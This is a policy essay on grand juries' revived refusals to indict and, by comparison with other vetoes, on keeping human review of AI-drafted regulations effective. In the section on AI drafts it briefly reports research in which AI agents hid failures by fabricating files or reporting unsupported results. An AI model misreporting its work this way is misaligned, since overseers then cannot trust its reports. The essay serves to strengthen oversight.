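
The official figures probably missed some refusals. The Bureau of Justice Statistics listed refusals among prosecutors' reasons for dropping a suspect, and in fiscal year 2006 they accounted for 15 of 29,677 decisions to do so. Salky (2026), in *Criminal Case Tracker*, a project of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, points out that this method counted a refusal only if prosecutors then brought no charges, so it left out cases in which they went to a second grand jury or brought a lesser charge.

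### The refusals since 2025

In August 2025 the Trump administration sent National Guard troops and extra federal officers into Washington, and prosecutors there brought a wave of felony charges. A grand jury refused to indict Sean Dunn, who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. Grand juries refused three times to indict Sidney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting an agent during an arrest she was filming. In December, two grand juries in Virginia refused, a week apart, to charge New York's attorney general, Letitia James, with mortgage fraud. James had sued Trump over his business dealings. On 10 February 2026 a Washington grand jury refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video telling soldiers they could refuse illegal orders.

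Just Security counted at least 18 publicly reported refusals to indict by July 2026, and Washington grand juries added two more in late October, bringing the total to at least 20. On 27 October, one refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her testimony to Congress about the 2021 attack on the Capitol, according to CBS News' *Grand jury declines to indict Trump critic Cassidy Hutchinson*. Three days later, another refused to charge a person the Justice Department accused of voting in two places in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026).

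Attorney General Todd Blanche says that such refusals happen regularly under any administration. Joyce Vance, who spent 25 years at the Justice Department, replies that Washington alone has had more refusals in a few months than she saw in her whole career (Chapman, *Blanche brushing off bungled plan to indict Dems outrages ex-prosecutor*).

Twenty refusals in less than two years do not by themselves prove a national rise, since the old average was 15 a year. But that average came from official national statistics, while the 20 are only the cases that became public. They are also heavily concentrated, and Salky could confirm refusals in only three of the 94 federal districts in the year to 20 January 2026. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui wrote in an opinion of 24 November 2026 that the grand jury had refused more cases in the last year than in the previous ten years combined, presumably referring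 to Washington, where he sits.

Any count of refusals to indict is incomplete because grand jury proceedings are secret. Under the federal rules, a grand jury has to report a refusal to a magistrate judge only if the suspect already faces a charge, and the judge need not publish it. The public learned of the refusal in the case of the six members of Congress only because someone told journalists. News reports also described several refusals in Los Angeles in the summer of 2025, but Salky found no confirmation of them in the court records.

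### Sceptical jurors or weaker cases

One possible explanation is that jurors have changed. Mike Fox of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, credits growing scepticism among jurors, according to Davis Vanguard's *As Grand Juries Say No, a Long-Quiet Safeguard Reemerges* (2026). Jeanine Pirro, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, also holds jurors responsible but thinks they are out of touch with crime. Zelinsky and Reiser suggest that earlier grand juries approved nearly everything partly because they trusted prosecutors to be fair.

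The alternative explanation is that the cases have changed. Prosecutors used to drop most weak cases, so grand jurors rarely saw them. Mondaq's *Grand Juries*, a law firm's analysis, notes that federal prosecutors declined 22 to 26 percent of the suspects or cases that investigators referred to them between 2020 and 2023. Under the Justice Department's manual, they should charge someone only if the evidence will probably convict at trial, a much higher standard than probable cause. Vance says that no grand jury ever refused her an indictment, and that this was because she chose which cases to present. If this explanation is right, grand juries were able to refuse all along but had little reason to.

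How well prosecutors filter cases can greatly affect how often grand juries refuse to indict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 proposed indictments lacks probable cause and that jurors catch a tenth of these. They will refuse one proposal in 10,000, which is close to the 2016 rate. If prosecutors then stop filtering and one proposal in 20 lacks probable cause, the same jurors will refuse one in 200, a fiftyfold increase, even though they are no more alert than before. If prosecutors had kept filtering, jurors who caught every bad case could have raised the rate only tenfold, unless they also refused cases that met the legal standard.

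There is good evidence that the filter weakened. Career prosecutors reportedly thought the evidence against James was insufficient before Trump's former personal lawyer, Lindsey Halligan, took over the office and obtained an indictment. A judge dismissed the indictment because Halligan's appointment was unlawful, so the department needed a new grand jury in December. In Los Angeles, the chief prosecutor reportedly overruled senior colleagues and told staff to disregard the manual.

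Prosecutors used to drop most cases involving threats against the president. According to Motivans, they declined to prosecute 78 percent of the 91 suspects in 2016. In August 2025, Washington prosecutors sought indictments for threats against Trump in at least two cases, and grand juries refused both. One suspect, Edward Dana, made his threat in police custody after telling officers that he was drunk and intellectually disabled.

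Washington prosecutors also moved to dismiss 20 of the 95 cases they had begun by criminal complaint over eight weeks in 2025. That is 21 percent, compared with 0.5 percent over the previous ten years. The increase is large enough to matter even though some of these dismissals followed refusals by grand juries and so are not wholly separate evidence.

Still, weak evidence does not explain every refusal. A magistrate judge heard the case against Reid in August 2025 and found probable cause, the standard grand jurors apply, yet three grand juries refused to indict her. Dunn told the police, "I did it. I threw a sandwich." His jurors can hardly have doubted what he did, and probably thought a felony charge was excessive. A careful prosecutor might also have filtered out his case as petty. A grand jury in 2015 would therefore probably never have seen it, so it is unclear whether one would have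 treated him differently.

Salky also lists three Washington gun cases in which grand juries refused to indict people with criminal convictions. The cases had no obvious political content, which is some evidence that jurors had become more sceptical. But the refusals came in the same months as the wave of weak cases, and other grand juries later indicted two of the three suspects.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

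Refusal rates by type of crime and district would help show whether jurors have become more sceptical or prosecutors' screening has broken down. If jurors have become more sceptical, they should also refuse ordinary drug and fraud cases more often, including in districts where prosecutors still screen carefully. If weaker screening is responsible, refusals should cluster where it broke down. The known refusals do cluster this way, but journalists pay more attention to political cases, so part of the pattern may come from reporting.

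A more direct test would ask present-day citizens to judge grand jury transcripts from before and after 2025, without names or dates. Refusing many cases that earlier grand juries had approved would suggest that jurors have changed, while approving the old cases and refusing the new ones would suggest that the cases have changed. A court would have to release the transcripts first. Salky counted acquittals in ten of 13 trials for assaulting or obstructing immigration agents, when the usual acquittal rate is between 12 and 17 percent, but trial verdicts are less helpful because trial jurors come from the same public as grand jurors and could share any new scepticism.

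Refusals stayed near zero for decades, even though courts kept replacing grand jurors. A newly sworn juror has not approved anything yet, so habit can't be the whole reason for the low refusal rate. Filtering, the low standard of proof and the one-sided hearings are better candidates because they outlasted each set of jurors. Habit could still develop within a term, which courts could check by comparing refusal rates in a grand jury's first weeks and last months, much as Yu and colleagues compared early and late reviews of AI-written code.

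Weaker filtering probably explains most of the change. It may also have made jurors more sceptical, since each case that publicly collapses gives later jurors a reason to doubt the prosecutor. Judges have also become less deferential. Judge April Perry, who handled a failed case in Chicago, said she had believed that most government lawyers try to do the right thing, but "that trust has been broken".

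### What protected the jurors' veto

Grand jurors don't risk their careers by refusing to indict. A prosecutor can't promote or fire them, whereas Boeing paid and supervised the people who checked its designs for the aviation regulator. The court draws jurors at random from a cross-section of the community, so the prosecutor can't choose agreeable ones, and new jurors have no long working relationship to protect. Their votes are also secret, so they don't have to defend a refusal in public, a protection that a doctor who overrules an AI system lacks.

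Many of the cases also depended on questions that people can answer without training, such as whether throwing a sandwich deserves a felony charge. Jurors should find it harder to refuse charges in technical cases because they rely more on the prosecutor's explanation, although two grand juries did refuse to charge James with bank fraud.

A grand jury's refusal also takes effect with little cooperation from anyone else. Trump could keep fighting Iran after Congress told him to stop, but prosecutors can't try a felony without an indictment unless the defendant agrees.

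Grand jurors can refuse to indict when even the prosecutor's own account is unconvincing, but they have little chance of discovering what it leaves out. In one Minnesota case, prosecutors later disclosed evidence that contradicted the charges, and the authorities began investigating whether two immigration agents had lied to the grand jury. In Chicago, judges or prosecutors ended several cases after officers' body-camera footage contradicted sworn statements. The judges of the surveillance court have the same problem, because they also hear only the government's side.

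### Another grand jury or a lesser charge

Prosecutors can try again after a grand jury refuses to indict. The Justice Department's manual requires only the approval of the district's chief prosecutor, and Zelinsky and Reiser cite reports that a senior official told prosecutors to "simply impanel new grand juries". They argue that this violates the Constitution, because the right to a grand jury means little if the government can keep looking for a compliant one. Repeated attempts can succeed even if grand juries usually refuse. If each grand jury independently had a 70 percent chance of refusing a case, a prosecutor who could try three would get an indictment 66 percent of the time.

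Prosecutors in Chicago did secure an indictment on a later attempt, against six protesters known as the Broadview Six, for conspiring to impede an officer outside an immigration detention centre. Just Security reports that jurors refused to indict at the first presentation, the second ended early, and the third produced the indictment in October 2025. The Los Angeles Times article *A failed case against ICE protesters puts Trump's top Chicago prosecutor under scrutiny* (2026) reports that jurors refused twice and changed their minds only after a rare address from the chief prosecutor, Andrew Boutros.

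One of Boutros's prosecutors had staked the case on her own credibility, talked to two jurors outside the room and dismissed another after an argument. Dismissing an opponent removes someone who might persuade the others, though an indictment still needs 12 votes. Secrecy protects grand jurors from outside pressure, but it had also hidden the pressure inside the room. Judge Perry ordered the government to give her the full transcripts, and it dropped the case in May 2026. Boutros testified on 2 December that his office may have made honest errors but did not try to deceive the judge, who has not yet ruled on its conduct.

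Prosecutors can also charge a *misdemeanour*, a less serious offence that needs no grand jury. They did this with Reid and Dunn, and trial juries acquitted both. In one of the Washington gun cases, a federal grand jury refused the charge, so prosecutors took it to a local grand jury, which approved it. A magistrate judge rejected the result, but the district's chief judge allowed the method because of Washington's special legal status.

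In October 2026 prosecutors filed a criminal complaint charging two former FBI officials with lying to Congress, without first going to a grand jury. The department announced the charges 11 days before the midterm elections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Cannot Be Ignored'* (2026). Faruqui dismissed the case on 2 November for lack of probable cause, and later wrote that the government had been afraid to face a grand jury. If he is right, grand juries' recent refusals to indict are deterring prosecutors from seeking some indictments. But the refusals do not prevent the harm an accusation can do before anyone reviews it. Judges in Washington have also complained that prosecutors kept people in jail on local charges while deciding whether to seek federal ones.

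### Telling a judge about refusals

After a grand jury refused to indict the six members of Congress, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the Washington federal court expanded the reporting rules. His order of 4 March 2026 requires that a magistrate judge be notified of every refusal there, even when the suspect does not already face a charge. The federal court for northern Illinois, which includes Chicago, has adopted a similar requirement, and the one in Massachusetts has proposed it. In September the watchdog group CREW asked the committee responsible for the federal criminal rules to consider a national version.

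In the Hutchinson case, a prosecutor gave such notice by telling Faruqui in open court that a grand jury had rejected an indictment, but did not name the suspect or the charge, as The Straits Times' *Grand jury declines to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson* reports. Journalists learned her name from another source. The department can try again to charge her.

Robert Weisberg, a law professor at Stanford, told Bloomberg Law that a public record of refusals could help Congress question prosecutors whose cases keep failing. It would also supply some of the figures needed to tell whether refusals result from sceptical jurors or weak cases. But the new rules require notice to a judge, not to jurors, so a second grand jury may still consider a case without knowing that the first one refused it.

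## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases. Heads of state take up two rows because their refusals ended differently. The code-review and colonoscopy rows are evidence only about capacity, since those reviewers never faced a crisis. "Enough" skill means enough for the particular decision.

| Case | Length of disuse | Skill | Information | Standing | Time available | Default | Did the refusal hold? |
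|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI code review (capacity only) | None, but requests for changes halved with experience | Not measured | Full code, though the agent may write the tests | Clear | Hours | Change waits | Not tested |
| Colonoscopy (capacity only) | Three months of part-time AI use | Detection fell in Poland, no clear loss in Norway | Direct view | No veto involved | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not tested |
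| Patriot crews, 2003 | 12 years since the last war | Weak | Mostly the computer's | Formal, but training discouraged refusal | About a minute or less | Fires, in automatic mode | No refusal before the two fatal shots |
| FAA and the 737 MAX | 6 years since the last grounding | Strong but thinly staffed | Mostly Boeing's | Clear in law, but specialists had little | Years before approval, four months between crashes | No flights before approval, flights continue after it | Yes, but only after the second crash |
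| OpenAI's board, 2023 | No known earlier refusal | Inexperienced | Two insiders and the directors' own dealings | Clear in law, but staff and investors resisted | No deadline | Chief executive stays | No, reversed in five days |
| Belgium, 1990, and Luxembourg, 2008 | Long, with assent automatic | Enough | Full | Almost none | Weeks or months | No law without assent | No, others worked around it |
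| Australia, 1975 | 74 years | Enough, with legal advice | Public | Disputed, but officials obeyed | Weeks | Government stays | Yes |
| US Congress, 2026 | 53 years, never completed | Enough | Partly the administration's | Doubtful in law | Months | War ends after 60 days, but the president disputed the count | No, ignored |
| South Korea, 2024 | Almost 44 years | Enough | First-hand | Strong | Two and a half hours | Martial law continues | Yes |
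| US grand juries, 2025–26 | Very rare use | Enough for simple charges | The prosecutor's | Strong | About half an hour per person | No indictment | Often, but prosecutors can try again |

### Does longer disuse make revival less likely?

The powers that worked had gone unused for longer, on average, than those that failed. The refusals that held in Australia and South Korea followed 74 and almost 44 years without use, while those that failed in the US Congress and Saskatchewan followed 53 and 24. With only four cases, the difference could easily be chance, but the cases do not support the claim that a veto is less likely to work the longer it goes unused.

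The comparison may also understate the harm of disuse, because it includes only vetoes that somebody tried to use. It would leave out the most thoroughly lapsed powers, such as the British monarch's power to refuse assent, if nobody dares to use them.

Disuse probably affects each capacity differently. Skill fades when people stop practising, even if no bad proposal ever arrives. Standing seems to fade when a veto holder passes up chances to refuse, as Canada's federal governments did with provincial laws. Disuse affects information only indirectly, because a reviewer who never refuses has little reason to pay for a source besides the drafter. The health ministry's office could therefore lose much of its skill by approving 400 sound drafts and still keep most of its standing. An office that wrote rules by hand but let visibly flawed drafts through would keep most of its skill but lose much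 of its standing.

### South Korea and the US Congress

Both legislatures used a majority vote to order a president to stop using armed force. Yoon complied and Trump did not, probably in part because South Korea's clause is in its constitution while the American procedure is legally doubtful. As a result, a Korean soldier who went on obeying Yoon risked prison for insurrection, while an American officer who stopped bombing because of the resolution would have disobeyed a superior without a court ruling to rely on.

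The majorities also differed. The Korean vote was unanimous and crossed party lines, while the Senate's majority lasted a day, so Trump had good reason to think he could outlast it. But a large majority is not enough by itself, since Rhee ignored one in 1952.

A refusal is more likely to hold if the people or machines that carry out proposals will not act without approval. For draft 401, the hospitals' software should therefore reject any rule that lacks the office's signature. The contractor should not be free to decide whether "not approved" was a clerical error.

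### Grand juries and the FAA

Grand jurors, who need no expertise, refused weak charges, while the FAA, which employs engineers, approved the 737 MAX. Both relied mainly on the drafter, the prosecutor or Boeing, for facts. Jurors could tell from the prosecutor's own account that throwing a sandwich did not deserve a felony charge, but even a skilled engineer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment.

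Ordinary judgement is enough to reject an obviously bad proposal, but finding a technical fault takes expertise. Jurors given Boeing's file would almost certainly have approved the aircraft. Expertise is not enough, however, if the drafter leaves out the important facts or if managers overrule the experts, as they did over the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

Draft 401 poses a technical problem like the FAA's, but it is easier in one respect because the dangerous cross-reference is in the draft. A skilled reader who also has the existing rules can find it without the drafter's cooperation.

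### OpenAI and Luxembourg

OpenAI's directors and Luxembourg's Grand Duke Henri each used a power they clearly had in law, but failed to get their way. OpenAI's board could still dismiss a chief executive after Altman's return, while Henri lost the power to refuse assent to laws. This is largely because Luxembourg's parliament could amend the constitution, whereas OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave but could not change the board's powers.

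Abolition does more lasting damage. After a reversal the power remains, though later directors know what happened to the people who used it.

An organisation that finds an AI reviewer's human supervisor inconvenient can replace the supervisor for refusing too often or remove the approval step. Removing the step may be very easy. Claude Code users had switched off permission checks in a quarter of interactive sessions.

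### What carries over to AI drafts

AI-drafted proposals often have the kind of technical content that made the FAA's work difficult. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that AI agents work well in software partly because errors show up quickly, while legal work has to be checked by a qualified practitioner. An official reviewing a dispensing rule therefore lacks the automatic help that a programmer can get.

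Volume makes this worse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. An overloaded reviewer then checks each draft less, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Speed is a more avoidable problem. A Patriot crew had to decide before the missile arrived, but a ministry can usually postpone a rule, so it need not approve a draft in minutes just because an AI system wrote it in minutes.

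The drafter may also control the evidence by writing the summary, the tests and the explanatory note. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or reporting unsupported results. They suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. If the drafter cannot edit the log, it could be a better record than the one the FAA had of Boeing's internal decisions.

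None of the nine cases fully covers a situation in which people can no longer supply an alternative to what they reject. When South Korea's Assembly refused martial law, the country returned to its ordinary laws, and when a grand jury refuses an indictment, the suspect remains uncharged. The closest case is OpenAI, where the directors could not replace the staff who threatened to leave. If nobody in the ministry can write a dispensing rule, the office can still reject draft 401 and keep the old rules. It has much less freedom to refuse if the old rules are about to expire or do not cover a new medicine, because the only replacement may be another draft from the same system.

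Other AI systems could supply some of the missing skill and information. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with 100 planted errors. Every system struggled with errors of omission, and there were seven errors that none of them found. The paper also cites a similar test by Chenhao Tan's research group at the University of Chicago, in which the best set-up found 71.6 percent of the errors. That would greatly help an office that now finds almost none. But the benchmark did not measure false alarms, and a reviewer should worry most about omissions when the drafter controls the evidence.

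AI reviewers can also trust a good record too much. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked AI-written briefs for wrong figures by looking up lines in companies' financial statements. When the experimenters told it that only 3 percent of drafts had an error, although 30 percent did, it made about seven fewer checks per draft. Nine checks were enough to catch every planted error. An office could reduce this problem by not telling the AI reviewer about the drafter's record, though it can hardly hide that record from its own staff.

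A good AI checker may also erode the skills of the people who must take over when it fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulated organisations that choose how much human skill to maintain. While the checkers worked, the organisation with the best one detected 99.3 percent of errors and the organisation with the worst detected 86.8 percent. When the checkers first failed, staff who had relied on the best one detected only 21.5 percent of errors, while staff who had relied on the worst detected 75 percent. These figures come from a model, not from real organisations. The organisation with the best checker also had lower expected costs, so letting skill decline was not a mistake by its own standards.

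### Optimism and pessimism

The optimistic case is that legal powers can survive decades of disuse and that people can become attentive quickly. For years grand juries almost never refused to indict, but they refused more often once prosecutors brought weaker cases. AI can also improve human review. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women in which AI-supported reading of breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. The AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. If AI checkers are cheap, an office could have several of them read every draft, which few human reviewers have had time to do.

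Pessimists can reply that the successful revivals did not require anyone to find a hidden technical fault. Korean legislators knew that their country was not at war, and Australia's Governor-General knew that the government was running out of money. The FAA did have to understand a technical fault, and it acted only after a second crash. People who are tired of approving requests can also approve an obviously dangerous one, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

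The pessimistic case is stronger for flaws like the one in draft 401, because someone must look, understand the cross-reference and get others to act. Obviously outrageous proposals favor the optimistic case, since outsiders will probably notice them and support a refusal.

### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the projected items also caught more of the real ones that testers tried to smuggle through. Their odds of catching a real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their score on the projected images.

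This is good evidence that planted errors measure something real, but weaker evidence that they improve detection. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

Experiments suggest that planted targets mainly make people readier to raise an alarm. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers look for simulated tumours. The researchers planted enough extra tumours to raise the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and compared this with having two people read each image. With the planted tumours, volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without stayed about the same. *Individual differences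 predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these also increased false alarms.

More false alarms may be acceptable when a miss could poison a child. But planted errors have to resemble the real danger. In one experiment that Chen and Howe describe, frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns, so planting spelling mistakes would probably not prepare the ministry's office for a disabled dosage check. The effect of a burst also fades within a few dozen images. Keeping the share of bad drafts at 44 percent would require nearly four fake drafts for every five genuine ones, which few offices could manage.

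Measuring whether staff are checking takes less effort. If the office had planted errors at the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, it would have seen about 12 in two years, too few to rank its staff, since Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per person for even modest reliability. But an office able to catch half of them would miss all 12 only about once in 4,000 times, so catching none would be convincing evidence that nobody was checking.

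Planted errors keep reviewers attentive and reveal lost skill. They can also test standing if the exercise continues until the hospitals' contractor receives the refusal and has to act on it. The office would need a reliable way to withdraw a fake draft if everybody approved it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results for other purposes.

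### Work without assistance

Some regulators already require practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. An equivalent rule for the ministry's office might require each official to write one dispensing rule a month by hand.

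There is fairly good evidence that recent practice matters for pilots. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of 126 pilots, recent practice predicted precision on a manual approach better than total flying experience did, though this is a correlation. Some skills may need less protection than others, since Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill among endoscopists who had stopped using AI.

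Practice has to come before the crisis. If an office loses a tenth of its skill each month and new training takes four months to help, it must cover the current decision and those of the next three months with the skill it has. Gan and Gan calculate that it needs to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required level. Writing practice rules takes officials away from reviewing real ones, and they work more slowly than the AI system. In the simulation, guaranteeing that staff could detect half of all errors without the best checker raised the organisation's costs by about 15 percent.

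An organisation without enough skill can partly compensate by holding more proposals. In the same simulation, when the best checker failed, staff detected 21.5 percent of errors if they accepted a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and 50.6 percent if they accepted a rate of 20 percent. The ministry could adopt such a rule for days when its usual checks are unavailable, but this would also delay good drafts.

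### Rotation and new reviewers

Inspectors seem to become less effective as they grow familiar with a plant. In a study of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device factories, the risk of a later recall rose by 21 percent when the same investigator inspected a plant for the second time, and by 57 percent by the third visit (Medical Xpress, 2017). INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* reports the researchers' estimate that rotating inspectors could prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel.

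New people also make mistakes. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Toffel, 2015) summarises an analysis of nearly 17,000 factory audits, which found that auditors who had visited a factory before reported fewer violations, but so did less experienced and less trained teams. Rotation therefore protects attention and independence but sacrifices some skill. The FDA study suggests a compromise: an investigator may return to a plant but never inspects it twice in a row.

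Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers of AI-written code and checking long runs of approvals by one person. Rotation may help less than it did in factories, because many reviewers use the same AI systems. A new official who has approved hundreds of the system's drafts at another ministry is already familiar with its work. Grand juries also approved nearly everything, even though their jurors were replaced regularly.

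### Judging first and finding other sources

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see an AI system's recommendation. This protects their skill by giving them some practice, and it protects a little of their standing by leaving a record they can use to defend a refusal. But they may still not stick to their view. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors answered first and still abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time when the AI system was wrong.

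Judging first takes time, and people may dislike systems that make them do it. An official can't write a whole rule before reading each draft, but could list what the change must not affect. For example, writing "Dosage checks for children stay on" takes a few seconds and would give the reader of draft 401 something specific to look for.

Sources independent of the drafter keep the information reliable. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend independent verification for high-risk actions by AI systems. The best evidence for this comes from failures, such as the errors that judges missed in surveillance requests and the Chicago cases that collapsed over body-camera footage.

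A second reader of the same file is a poor substitute. Chen and Howe cite earlier work showing that when one of two searchers misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Gan and Gan warn that a human reviewer and a second AI model may rely on the same incorrect reference material. For draft 401, a hospital pharmacist who runs the new rule on test prescriptions would be more useful than another official who reads the explanatory note. Such testing costs money and delays the draft, and outsiders may need access to confidential systems.

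### Approvals that expire

If an approval expires unless someone renews it, a reviewer who has doubts can let it expire. This protects the reviewer's standing, because refusing no longer means overturning something already in force, but it doesn't protect the reviewer's skill or information.

The evidence comes from institutions, not experiments. The December funding deadline gives opponents of the Iran war leverage that their June resolution lacked. But an expiry date works poorly if the drafter controls how the time is counted, as with the 60-day limit on the war.

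Renewals also add work. If each of the office's approvals lasted two years, the office would have about 200 renewals in the third year on top of 200 new drafts, and would probably start approving the renewals automatically. Letting rules expire can also be dangerous, since a lapsed dispensing rule might remove a dosage check. It would be safer to let the AI system's permission to draft expire instead, as Boeing's authority to act for the FAA does unless the agency renews it. Existing rules would then stay in force, but the ministry would need people who could write new ones.
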